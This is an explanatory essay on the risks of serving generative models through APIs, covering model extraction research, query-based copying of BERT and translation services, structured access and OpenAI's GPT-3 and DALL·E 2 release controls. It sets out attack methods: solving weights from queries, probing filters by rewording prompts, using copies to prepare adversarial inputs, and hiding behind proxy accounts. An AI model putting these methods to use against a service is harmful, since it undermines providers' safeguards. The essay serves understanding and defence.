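# Risks of serving generative models through an API: probing, replication and what language-model experience taught about image models

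## What an API exposes, and what was known by 2020 about copying a model through one

A generative model is a program that produces text, pictures or other material in response to a request, usually a written prompt. A company that trains such a model can publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run it, and the company no longer controls its use. Alternatively, the company can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. A served model is one that outsiders can use only by sending requests. Large general-purpose language models became available to customers this way in 2020, and image generators followed in 2022.

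Serving a model through an API lets the provider refuse requests, cut off a customer or quickly fix a fault for everyone, none of which works once the weights are public. The safety policy of letting people use a model under controls while preventing them from copying or modifying it is called structured access. It assumes that a provider can answer millions of questions without giving away the model. Researchers had been attacking that assumption for years before anyone sold a large generative model, and by 2020 they had a fairly clear idea of where it fails.

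### The path of a request

A programmer who wants a language model to summarise customers' complaints opens an account and receives a key, a long secret string that her program attaches to each request. The provider uses the key to bill the account, limit how fast it can send requests and block it if necessary. But the key identifies only the account, not the person using it. A reseller can hide who is asking by passing strangers' requests through hundreds of accounts, a pool known as a proxy network.

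Her request first goes through a prompt filter, a classifier that can block it before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the provider's software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. The software converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. With only three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. Some models write out their working before the answer, and providers often hide or summarise this reasoning trace. An output filter checks the result, then the provider sends the answer to the customer and logs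 the exchange. A request and its answer together make one query, the unit of cost in everything that follows.

The log matters because a single query rarely reveals an attacker, so a provider has to look for patterns across thousands of stored queries. Every detector that does this has a false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags. Even a rate of 0.1 percent would produce ten thousand false alarms a day on a service that receives ten million legitimate requests daily.

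An image service has its accounts, filters and log in the same places as a text service and differs only in how it generates the output. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. One network turns the prompt into a list of numbers. The diffusion model uses those numbers to estimate which part of the noisy image is noise, and the software subtracts some of the estimate. This repeats, typically for some tens of rounds, often on a compressed version of the picture that a last network expands to full size. Images are easier to filter than text because the output filter examines the finished picture before the customer sees any of it, whereas a text service often sends words out while the model is still writing.

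| | Language model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Every service returns | the tokens of the answer | the pixels of the finished image |
| Some services also return | log-probabilities for the chosen token and a few rivals; a summary of the reasoning trace | a reworded version of the prompt |
| Providers usually withhold | weights, the full list of logits, the raw reasoning trace, filter scores | weights, the starting noise, the half-finished images, the noise estimate at each step, filter scores |

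The log-probabilities in the middle row are the logarithms of the probabilities computed from the logits. In the example with three tokens, they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, exactly as far apart as the logits they came from. A service that returns log-probabilities therefore reveals its model's logits, except for one additive constant that they all share. A finished image contains nothing comparable, because each of its colour values, about three million in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, depends on noise that the customer never sees and on dozens of passes through the network.

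### Risks of outputs and risks of serving

Serving a generative model through an API carries risks even if every output is harmless. A rival can copy a translation service using millions of its translations, and an output filter wouldn't prevent this because none of the translations is harmful. Most public argument about generative models concerns harmful outputs, such as a forged photograph or instructions for a weapon, which a good enough filter would remove.

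Two activities account for most of these risks. Probing means sending queries in order to learn how a model or its safeguards behave, and especially where they fail. A user whose request for a picture has run into the prompt filter, and who sends it again in thirty different wordings to see which ones pass, is probing. Replication means building a model with the abilities of another. A company that sends 100,000 customer questions to a competitor's model and trains its own support chatbot on the answers is replicating. (Replication can also do without queries, if the original's developers have published their methods and somebody re-implements them.)

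Copying a model by querying it is called model extraction. It usually relies on distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation is ordinary engineering when the teacher's owner agrees, and often the owner is shrinking its own model. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 over language models concern distillation at scale without the owner's consent.

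Probing and replication also make each other easier. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguished attackers who copy a model to steal it from attackers who copy it for reconnaissance. A reconnaissance attacker wants the copy for planning attacks on the original, not for running a competing service. The attacker can test many attacks on the copy, where the provider can't log them, and then send the original only the ones that worked on the copy.

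### Solving for the weights

For a simple enough model, copying takes only school algebra. A logistic regression is a model that multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. Undoing the squeeze leaves a linear equation:

ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose the inputs x and has read p from the answer, so the only unknowns are the d weights in w and the constant b. The attacker can solve for these d+1 unknowns with d+1 well-chosen queries.

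Suppose a lender serves a model that takes two inputs, income and missed payments (both on a standard scale), and returns the probability that an applicant will repay. The attacker queries (0,0) and gets 0.5. Since ln(0.5/0.5) is 0, b = 0. For (1,0) the answer is 0.731, and ln(0.731/0.269) is 1, so w₁ = 1. For (0,1) it is 0.119, and ln(0.119/0.881) is −2, so w₂ = −2. These three values define the whole model, so the attacker can calculate without another query that an applicant at (1,1) would score 0.269, and never has to pay the lender for a prediction again.

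Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, ran this attack on models they had trained on public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, costing less than ten cents at Google's prices, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not on the amount of training data. This is a problem for a business that trains models cheaply and earns the money back by charging for predictions, because a customer could have the service train on an enormous data set and then copy the resulting model with d+1 predictions.

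"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" also reports attacks on the live services of Amazon and BigML, using only models in the researchers' own accounts. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon's platform took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Where Amazon converted the inputs before the model saw them, the researchers first probed the service with queries to find out how. BigML's models were decision trees, which give no equations to solve, but the service returned a confidence value with each answer that could be used to identify the path the input had taken through the tree. By changing one input at a time and watching that value, the researchers mapped a whole tree in 1,150 queries.

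In another experiment they copied a face recogniser and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in its training data, which the owner had thought private. This took about a twentieth of the queries that an earlier method needed when it worked on the service directly.

The obvious defense is to return less information. Rounding the probabilities gives little protection. In the lender's case, answers of 0.73 and 0.12 instead of 0.731 and 0.119 still give weights of 0.99 and −1.99. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to stop the attack on models with several classes, and rounding to two or three only weakened it. Returning a label with no probability helps more. The exact attack on yes-or-no models then needed about 2,050 queries on average, roughly fifty times as many as with probabilities. But these models were small,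 and an attacker could still use 827 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original on over 99 percent of tested inputs, by retraining the copy in rounds and each time querying the inputs on which it was least certain.

### Why large networks have to be imitated

Neural networks also turn inputs into outputs by a formula with unknown weights, so in principle each answer gives the attacker an equation. But these equations are not linear and can't be solved directly. The attacker has to start from a guess and gradually improve it, and may get stuck on a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues still copied a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns. They used 11,125 queries, five per unknown, and the copy matched the original on 99.96 percent of test inputs. At the same ratio, a model with 175 billion weights (the size of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI began to serve in 2020)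 would need almost 900 billion queries. That is a crude extrapolation, and it leaves out the computing needed to solve the equations.

Jagielski and colleagues gave firmer reasons for pessimism about exact copies. A model's outputs don't determine its weights. In a network of the common ReLU type, where a unit passes on positive values and outputs zero for negative ones, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing any output. An attacker can therefore hope at best for a functionally equivalent network, one that gives the same output for every possible input. Even that can take too many queries to be practical. They constructed networks with 3k hidden units that take on the order of pᵏ queries to copy this way, where p is the number of values an input can take. For ordinary 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so with k = 10, or 30 hidden units, the attacker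 needs about 10²⁴ queries. These are pathological networks built to prove a theorem, and trained ones are probably easier to copy.

A direct attack shown to work in 2019 was narrow. It recovered the weights of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and it needed raw logits at 64-bit precision. Along any straight line through the input space, such a network's output consists of straight segments that meet at kinks, where a hidden unit switches on or off. The change in slope at a kink reveals that unit's weights, except for a sign that takes extra work to determine. Once the first layer is known, ordinary least squares gives the second. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, still judged complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights, although researchers recovered parts of such models in 2023 and 2024.

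People who want to copy a large model write or collect many inputs, send them to the service, save the answers, and train their own model to give the same answers to the same inputs. Their model's internals can be completely different from the original's.

Jagielski and colleagues separated two measures of how good a copy is, which earlier work had tended to conflate. Accuracy is the chance that the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity is the chance that it gives the original's answer, errors included. If an original gets 90 of 100 cases right and a copy gets all 100 right, the copy has an accuracy of 100 percent and a fidelity of 90 percent. The distinction remains in use, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) sorts attacks by it.

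Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the attacker's motive. Someone who wants to sell a service needs an accurate copy and doesn't need the original's mistakes, while someone looking for holes in a filter needs a copy that reproduces them. Suppose a filter fails to recognise one slang word for a drug. A copy that flags the word is a better filter, but it hides the gap from the attacker. A faithful copy also misses the word, so the attacker can find the gap by testing the copy at leisure.

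Fidelity was the harder goal. In one experiment on small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the same training data, settings and random seeds as the original model. The copies still agreed with the original on only 93.7 percent of test images, because of non-determinism in the graphics processors. With different seeds, agreement was 93.4 percent on test images and 67.1 percent on images altered to fool the original, which are the ones a reconnaissance attacker cares about.

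Accuracy was easier to copy, at least on simple tasks. For photographs of house numbers, 250 queries and a large stock of unlabelled pictures were enough to train a copy that was right 95.8 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for the original. Copying was harder for a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images, which had 84.2 percent accuracy on a standard test with a thousand categories. About 130,000 queries to it produced a copy with 64.5 percent accuracy. The same training with public human labels for the queried images gave 62.5 percent. The classifier's labels were therefore more useful than the human ones, but "extraction" overstates the result, because the copy was still almost twenty points less accurate than the original.

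### Copies of BERT, made from nonsense

BERT, which Google released in 2018 for anyone to download, brought language models into this research. Companies trained BERT a little further on their own tasks (fine-tuning) and could then serve the result. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could copy such a service without any of the task's training data.

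They tried two kinds of query: strings of random words from a vocabulary drawn from Wikipedia, and real Wikipedia sentences or paragraphs. For tasks with two-part inputs, they added a simple rule. A "question" about a passage, for instance, was made of random words from that passage, with a word like "what" in front and a question mark at the end. The attacker sent these queries to the service and fine-tuned a fresh copy of public BERT on the answers. The table gives accuracy on the task's real test questions, followed by agreement with the original model's answers, which Jagielski calls fidelity.

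| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original: accuracy | Copy from random words: accuracy / agreement | Copy from Wikipedia text: accuracy / agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 / 92.8 | 91.4 / 94.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 / 80.4 | 77.8 / 82.2 |
| Find the answer in a passage (word-overlap score) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
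| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 / 72.5 |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | not reported | 72.7 / 84.7 |

It is strange that gibberish queries work at all, since three people who tried to answer the nonsense questions matched the original's answers less than a quarter of the time, even on questions where five separately trained originals all agreed. The queries seem to work mostly because the student starts from BERT, whose weights are free, so it already has a good representation of English and has to learn only the task. When Krishna and colleagues used a smaller student network with no such pretraining, it scored 58.9 on the passage task with the Wikipedia queries, although the same network could reach 79.5 when trained on the real questions with the original's answers. A student built on XLNet, a stronger public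 model, did better still, scoring 89.2 when trained on the answers of a BERT service, within a point and a half of the original.

The simple defence from 2016 also failed here. When the service returned only its top label, the copies lost less than one percentage point.

The "services" were models that the researchers had trained themselves, and the costs are estimates from Google's price list, in part for tasks that Google didn't sell. The copies were also less faithful than the table suggests. On new nonsense queries of the kind they had trained on, their agreement with the original on the passage task was only 59.2 for Wikipedia queries and 50.5 for random words. Such copies are good enough to use in place of the original, but rather poor for learning how it behaves.

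Krishna and colleagues tested two defences. The first was a classifier that recognises nonsense queries so that the service can answer them at random. It told fake queries from real ones with about 99 percent accuracy, on test sets with equal numbers of each. But an attacker with access to real questions gets past it, and it may flag an honest customer's unusual text. The second defence was a watermark, in which the service deliberately answers one query in a thousand wrongly and keeps a list of these errors. A copy trained on the service's answers memorises some of them. Copies of the sentence-comparison model reproduced 52.8 percent of the planted errors after three passes over the data and 87.2 percent after ten, while copies from an unmarked service gave those answers 2.8 percent of the time. The watermark can't prevent a theft, and it can prove one only if the thief puts the copy where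 the owner can query it. A thief who expects a watermark can also retrain the copy on other queries.

Another drawback is that the provider has to store every wrong answer it has given to anybody, because it can't tell thieves from customers in advance. He, Xu and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* and proposed marking the choice of words instead. For each word on a list, a secret rule determines whether the service uses the British or the American spelling. A copy inherits these spellings, and a statistical test shows whether they could be due to chance. No customer gets a wrong answer, and the provider needs to store only the rule.

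### Copies of Google, Bing and Systran

*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) added two elements missing from earlier work, a commercial service and a task whose answer is a whole sentence. The researchers sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public data set to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a separate model on each service's German output. The services returned only text, without probabilities, and the researchers knew nothing about the systems' design.

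BLEU, the usual measure for translation, scores from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human reference. On news text, Google's system scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5, Bing's scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and Systran's scored 27.8 and its copy 27.6. On transcripts of talks, a type of text the copies had not trained on, they scored within 0.9 of the originals. From Nepali to English, where good training data are scarce, Google's system scored 22.1, its copy 22.0 and the best public system 15.1. This last result is perhaps the most telling, because copying produced a better system than anyone had yet built from public data.

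Wallace and colleagues estimated that the English-German data could be collected for as little as $10. That would pay for about 6,200 hours on the cheapest rented machines, which would fetch translations from the free web demo one sentence at a time. Through the official APIs, the same text would have cost $6,000 at Bing and $12,803 at Google. None of these figures includes training. The difference arose mainly because many public demos at the time did not limit the number of requests. Pricing the API to deter copying would have achieved little while the demo gave the same translations for free.

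They then searched the copies for damaging inputs and tried those inputs on the real services. With the copy's weights, an attacker can compute which change to an input word will most alter the output, which is impossible through the API. Changing one token made a temperature of 102°F come out as 22°C. A string of junk words appended to a sentence made Bing omit the string and everything after it from the translation in 76 of 100 tests. For attacks that aimed to turn one chosen word into its opposite, between 12 and 23 percent of those that succeeded on a copy also worked on the original. Attacks prepared on an ordinary translation model, trained on public data without any copying, worked on Google 8.8 percent of the time. Most attacks failed on the real services, but an attacker can prepare many on the copy with little effort, so a success rate of one in five is enough.

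To defend against copying, the translation service generates 100 alternative translations for each request, discards those that differ too much from its first choice, and returns the one that would most disrupt the training of a copy. In a simulation, this lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's own from 34.6 to 33.8. The defence therefore gives honest customers worse translations and requires more computing from the provider, while the copy remains usable.

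It was, and still is, reasonable to question whether copying a model is worthwhile. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case against it. The copier still has to find suitable inputs and pay for training, and may need more expertise than honest development would take. In the paper's comparison, a method that generates its own query images used 20 million queries on a ten-category task and reached 41 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent for the original model. The paper proposes a simpler method that sends public photographs from categories with names similar to the target's, and this reached 94 percent with 100,000 queries. That result shows extraction can be practical when the images are very small and the service returns full probabilities, conditions that favor the copier.

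Text services already looked more vulnerable to copying in 2020, because a copier could download suitable inputs for free and, for many tasks, a pretrained model to train on them. However, every service in these experiments did one job. A translation service has a fairly small range of right answers for any sentence, and a few million sentences cover the job well. No comparable set of inputs covers a model that attempts whatever a customer types, and none of these experiments had tried to copy such a model.

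## 2019 to 2022: GPT-3 is served and misuse takes unexpected forms

OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API in June 2020, and customers could try it on almost any task they could describe in English. OpenAI had released its predecessor, GPT-2, differently, by publishing the weights in stages over nine months of 2019. That experience explains much of how it served GPT-3.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

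GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. In February 2019 the company therefore released only a version with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the pauses gave researchers time to study the risks of one size before the next was released.

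When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence of misuse. This was weak evidence that misuse was rare, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers and OpenAI had no log of what they did. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had also trained a detector that caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, but it considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

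The staged release allowed time for this research, but it couldn't stop determined people from obtaining the model. Students replicated GPT-2 from the published method, and OpenAI conceded that motivated actors could do so even without a release. OpenAI also could not have taken the weights back if serious misuse had appeared in 2020.

### Why GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's computers

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened its API to a limited group of customers and gave three reasons for not publishing its models' weights (OpenAI, 2020). First, selling access would pay for its research. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that published weights would have helped few people outside big companies, whereas small businesses could afford an API. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing a customer's access.

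The commercial reason would have led to an API even for a harmless model, so the decision alone doesn't show how much safety mattered. An API also carries a danger that downloadable weights do not, because people who could never have got GPT-2 running can type a request into a web page. OpenAI had warned in its report on GPT-2 that an easy public API could let people without technical skill misuse a model.

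### Lending the tool and keeping the blueprint

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, turned OpenAI's practice into a general argument. Shevlane points out that a model is both information (a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on) and a tool that does useful work. Debate about publishing AI research had focused on the information and which parts of it to withhold. Shevlane thought this could never work well for a technology with both good and bad uses, because people would learn either too little to use the model or enough to use it for any purpose, good or bad.

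His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive replies. Its developers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could get no replies unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them every reply, including the offensive ones. Recipients can also pass the information to others.

Structured access instead lets people use a model without giving them a copy, which Shevlane compares to issuing a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. It requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the model or building their own version. A user who can do either can get around the use controls. By this standard GPT-2's release was not structured access, because anyone could modify the models OpenAI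 had published. OpenAI held back the larger models for a while, but this did not specifically limit harmful uses, since a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks too.

The argument depends on the second set of controls. Shevlane knew that attackers could train a copy of a model on its answers, and he suggested limiting the number of queries each user could make. A limit would stop a careless copier, but in 2022 nobody knew whether it could protect a general-purpose model from someone with many accounts.

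### Between closed and open

Irene Solaiman worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing a model in six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | at most a few samples chosen by the developer | Imagen, Google's image generator |
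| Staged | successive versions over a set period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | a web page or chat window | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API | requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | the weights, but not every other component | OPT, Meta's language model |
| Fully open | weights, code, training data and documentation | GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI |

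The more open a release is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study the model and the less control its developer has over misuse. Staged release fits this scale of openness badly, since it describes a timetable and GPT-2's early stages were already downloadable. An API lets researchers run systematic tests, which is hard through a chat window, while the provider can still track each account. It can also reveal more than the provider intends. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the models behind its API, but Solaiman notes that EleutherAI worked them out by testing the models through the API.

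Critics first objected that an API concentrates power in its provider. On 22 September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in its own products, when tens of thousands of others had applied to use the API (OpenAI, 2020). Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access and leave the provider to apply them. He also doubts that publishing weights spreads power, because it lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say in what everyone else does with it. And some technologies mostly help those who already have power, as handcuffs help the police and surveillance software helps employers, since employees can't install it on their bosses' devices.

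These are good arguments against assuming that openness brings equality, but they don't justify the 2020 arrangement, in which OpenAI made the rules, applied them and earned money from the result. Shevlane's remedy required outside institutions that didn't exist yet. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed one in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022). Their review board would develop common norms for giving researchers access, so that developers would not each decide alone.

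The second objection, made by Meta's researchers in *OPT* (2022), was that restricted access had limited outsiders' ability to study how and why large language models work. Meta offered the weights of its models with up to 66 billion parameters for download, and offered researchers the weights of a GPT-3-sized model on request. OpenAI did have an academic access programme, but in September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and very few places. Shevlane proposed that researchers send the provider a program to examine the model's internals, and that the provider run it and return the results. That could work technically, but researchers would still depend on the provider's cooperation.

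This kind of dependence makes a provider's safety claims hard to check. For example, only OpenAI has the logs that could prove its filter works. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), written by a large group of researchers led from Stanford, suggests that independent auditors examine models during a staged release and that a neutral board choose the auditors. Otherwise, auditors might fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

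### The controls on GPT-3

OpenAI began with a private beta, which was free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). The small group of customers gave OpenAI a chance to discover uses it had not foreseen and limited the damage from them. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries, citing progress with its other safeguards (OpenAI, 2021).

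Customers could experiment on their own, but they needed OpenAI's approval before an application went live. An application counted as live once it served more than five people, even if they were colleagues, according to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for GPT-3 developers. OpenAI could revoke a developer's key without warning for launching without approval. Reviewers asked who the users would be, what could go wrong and how open-ended the application was. Open-endedness mattered because an application that passed on any prompt would let people OpenAI had not vetted use the model for anything. Extracting keywords from a passage was generally acceptable, spam was forbidden, and OpenAI decided case by case on tools for writing social media posts.

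Shevlane describes how a developer could restrict a chatbot to mathematics. Before the user's question, the application inserts a few sample questions and answers, including one where the bot declines to answer a question about politics. This works only if the model generalises from the examples, and a user can probe for questions where it doesn't.

Some developers found the rules arbitrary. One complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the rules had changed halfway through his project and that the ban on romantic replies protected OpenAI's image rather than users. A reply quoted the risks OpenAI had in mind, such as wrong answers in a medical emergency, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence.

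Token quotas capped how much text a customer could generate in total, and rate limits capped how fast it could send requests. Both hinder bulk misuse, such as spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support with masses of invented comments), but neither hinders someone who needs only one harmful answer. OpenAI also required developers to limit and verify their own users.

The API was soon producing far more text than people could read. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports more than 300 live applications and an average of 4.5 billion words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would have taken 37,500 people. OpenAI therefore built a classifier that labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and set it to err on the side of caution, which meant more false positives.

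Developers had to add this filter to their applications themselves, and not all of them did. In the forum thread about chatbots, one developer recalled asking a bot without the filter whether a certain racist word was racist, and the bot said no. The filter also couldn't reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable adult content, so in November 2021 OpenAI prohibited all adult content, even for customers with a legitimate use for it.

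The maximum output length was meant to keep people from using GPT-3 to automate the long misleading articles that people had written by hand in earlier influence operations. In *Content Completer requirements library*, another forum thread, developers quoted a rule against tools that wrote more than about two sentences, or 30 tokens, on a topic of the user's choice. They also pointed to an established product that wrote whole paragraphs, and asked whether OpenAI was creating monopolies for early customers. OpenAI replied that older approvals and selected partners could be exceptions.

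A limit on each request is easy to get around. OpenAI sometimes approved tools that summarised up to 150 tokens of input, provided they used the content filter. In the thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer concluded from the answers he got that OpenAI might approve splitting a 600-token text into four requests.

OpenAI later stopped requiring prior approval for applications. According to the change log in its *Usage policies*, from October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for a decision, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI then relied on monitoring by software and people to catch violations after they occurred.

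### What OpenAI found in its logs

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned from almost two years of serving GPT-3. OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model, and their purposes were much more varied than influence operations. The company had prepared for misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It also found spam promoting dubious medical products and people using GPT-3 to role-play racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of this misuse, and other kinds were more common than it had expected.

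OpenAI found that its forecasts had given too little weight to spam and role-play, but it did not publish counts showing that these were more frequent than influence operations. The misuse it detected was also not a random sample, because racist role-play is easy to spot in a log, while a competent propagandist's requests look much like an advertising agency's. OpenAI may have found few influence operations because there were few, or because its monitoring missed them.

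The length limit turned out not to be worth having. In a pilot study of long-form writing, OpenAI found that restrictions on output had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to suspect that short texts were the greater risk, since a campaign can use them to amplify a misleading story or make it look popular. I trust the point about short texts more than the pilot's result, because the pilot involved only a few customers, who knew OpenAI was studying them.

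Academic benchmarks were of limited help. OpenAI found that some measured only one narrow harm, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although customers ask the model to write, and the benchmark prompts did not resemble customers' prompts. The benchmarks also left out kinds of text associated with misuse in practice, such as erotica. OpenAI instead built its own classifiers and measures, which it also used to clean the training data of later models. It admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's own data less aggressively because it first regarded the model as an internal research project, and that it had reacted slowly to misuse where it had no clear policy.

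Developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a series of models fine-tuned to follow users' intentions, to the original GPT-3. The InstructGPT models were also less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text, but OpenAI cautioned that safety and commercial value would not always coincide.

These are all the provider's own findings, and outsiders could not check them. OpenAI said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics on incidents that year. The figure of "hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not specify whether it was counting developers or the people who used their applications. It could be around one percent of the tens of thousands of developers on the platform, or a tiny fraction of those users.

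The retrospective also barely covers copying. It describes quotas and rate limits as ways to track usage and curb spam. Yet the 2020 copies of translation services had needed about 4.5 million sentences. At 20 words each, that is 90 million words, or 2 percent of GPT-3's average daily output in early 2021, so copying at that scale would hardly have stood out in the total traffic. OpenAI did restrict the use of its outputs to train competing models, and its later notice *We're updating our Usage Policies* clarified that restriction.

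### From one company's practice to common advice

On 2 June 2022 three providers of language models, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint recommendations in *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). They advised providers to publish rules of use and enforce them with rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring for unusual activity. They also advised providers to evaluate their models, document known weaknesses, consult people of diverse backgrounds and disclose what they learn about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the initiative.

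The recommendations closely follow what OpenAI was already doing. They set no thresholds that would let an outsider decide whether a company complied, and they again leave out copying. In a supporting statement, Liang asked for more voices from academia and civil society, because the legitimacy of the process matters as well as its result.

The three companies had drawn their advice from text alone. OpenAI had by then begun to admit users to DALL·E 2, its image generator, and the lessons it could bring from GPT-3 were roughly these:

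1. A provider that keeps the weights can stop misuse that it could not stop after publishing them. For images, this holds only as long as blocked users can't turn to a comparable model elsewhere.
2. A small group of early users reveals the main kinds of misuse before the public arrives.
3. The misuse that a provider fears most is a poor guide to what users will try. If so, political forgeries should not be the main problem on an image service.
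4. Limiting the size of each output does little to reduce violations. The nearest equivalents for images are limits on resolution and on the number of pictures per prompt.
5. Rate limits and quotas are useful against bulk misuse, but not against a single harmful output. They should therefore matter less for images if one picture can do serious damage.
6. A service of any size needs automatic filters, and where a filter can't separate harmful from acceptable content, the provider ends up banning the whole category.
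7. Real usage teaches a provider more about misuse than academic benchmarks do.
8. Customers prefer models that follow their intentions, and such models are also safer. An image model that follows prompts more exactly might instead be more dangerous.
9. Copying needs no special defence beyond quotas and terms of use. Nobody had stated this as a lesson, but providers acted as if it were true.

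## 2022: DALL·E 2 and the first lessons carried over to images

OpenAI presented DALL·E 2 in April 2022. The model generated almost photorealistic images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from short descriptions, and it could edit images that users uploaded. OpenAI kept the weights private, as it had with GPT-3, but did not offer the model through its API until November. The company called DALL·E 2 a research project, as The Decoder's *OpenAI DALL-E puts the art in artificial intelligence* reported, and let people try it on a website as the DALL·E 2 Preview. In Solaiman's terms, the Preview was a hosted release, one level more closed than GPT-3's.

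*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's paper describing the model, includes a short section on risk. It recommends assessing an image generator's risks for a particular deployment, taking into account the training data, the guardrails, the setting and who will have access. The same weights may be fairly harmless behind a filtered website with a few hundred users but dangerous if anyone can download them. This is sensible advice for a company deciding how to release its own model, but it doesn't help with what other people will build after seeing the model and reading the paper, which turned out to matter more in 2022.

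### Four hundred trusted users

In February 2022, before launching DALL·E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first. OpenAI agreed and gave access to about 400 people, for non-commercial use only.

Pamela Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI explained the 400-user limit in a system card (a document about a model's risks), *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*. They wrote that a group of this size would generate few enough images for people to review them and study potential misuse. They described the limits as in line with the structured access that had informed GPT-3's release, citing Shevlane. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* gives their breakdown of the group: 200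 OpenAI employees, ten creatives, a few researchers and 165 "company friends", who included board members, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and relatives of staff. A timeline that OpenAI (2022) published in September mentions only 200 users, apparently leaving out the employees.

OpenAI changed one practice with DALL·E 2 by studying the model for three months before letting anyone sell its images. GPT-3's first customers had built commercial products while scholars were still testing the model for bias. When Vox asked Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team in 2021 whether that order made sense, she acknowledged that it might have to change for future models.

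The Preview's 400 users, though, were a poor guide to how strangers would misuse the model. At least nine in ten worked for OpenAI or were friends of the company, so they had good reason to behave well. GPT-3's early customers, by contrast, were outsiders with purposes of their own, some of which surprised OpenAI. Users close to the company can still find faults in a model, such as stereotyped pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. OpenAI acknowledged other drawbacks, including that access by invitation favours certain groups, but judged the limit right overall for a start.

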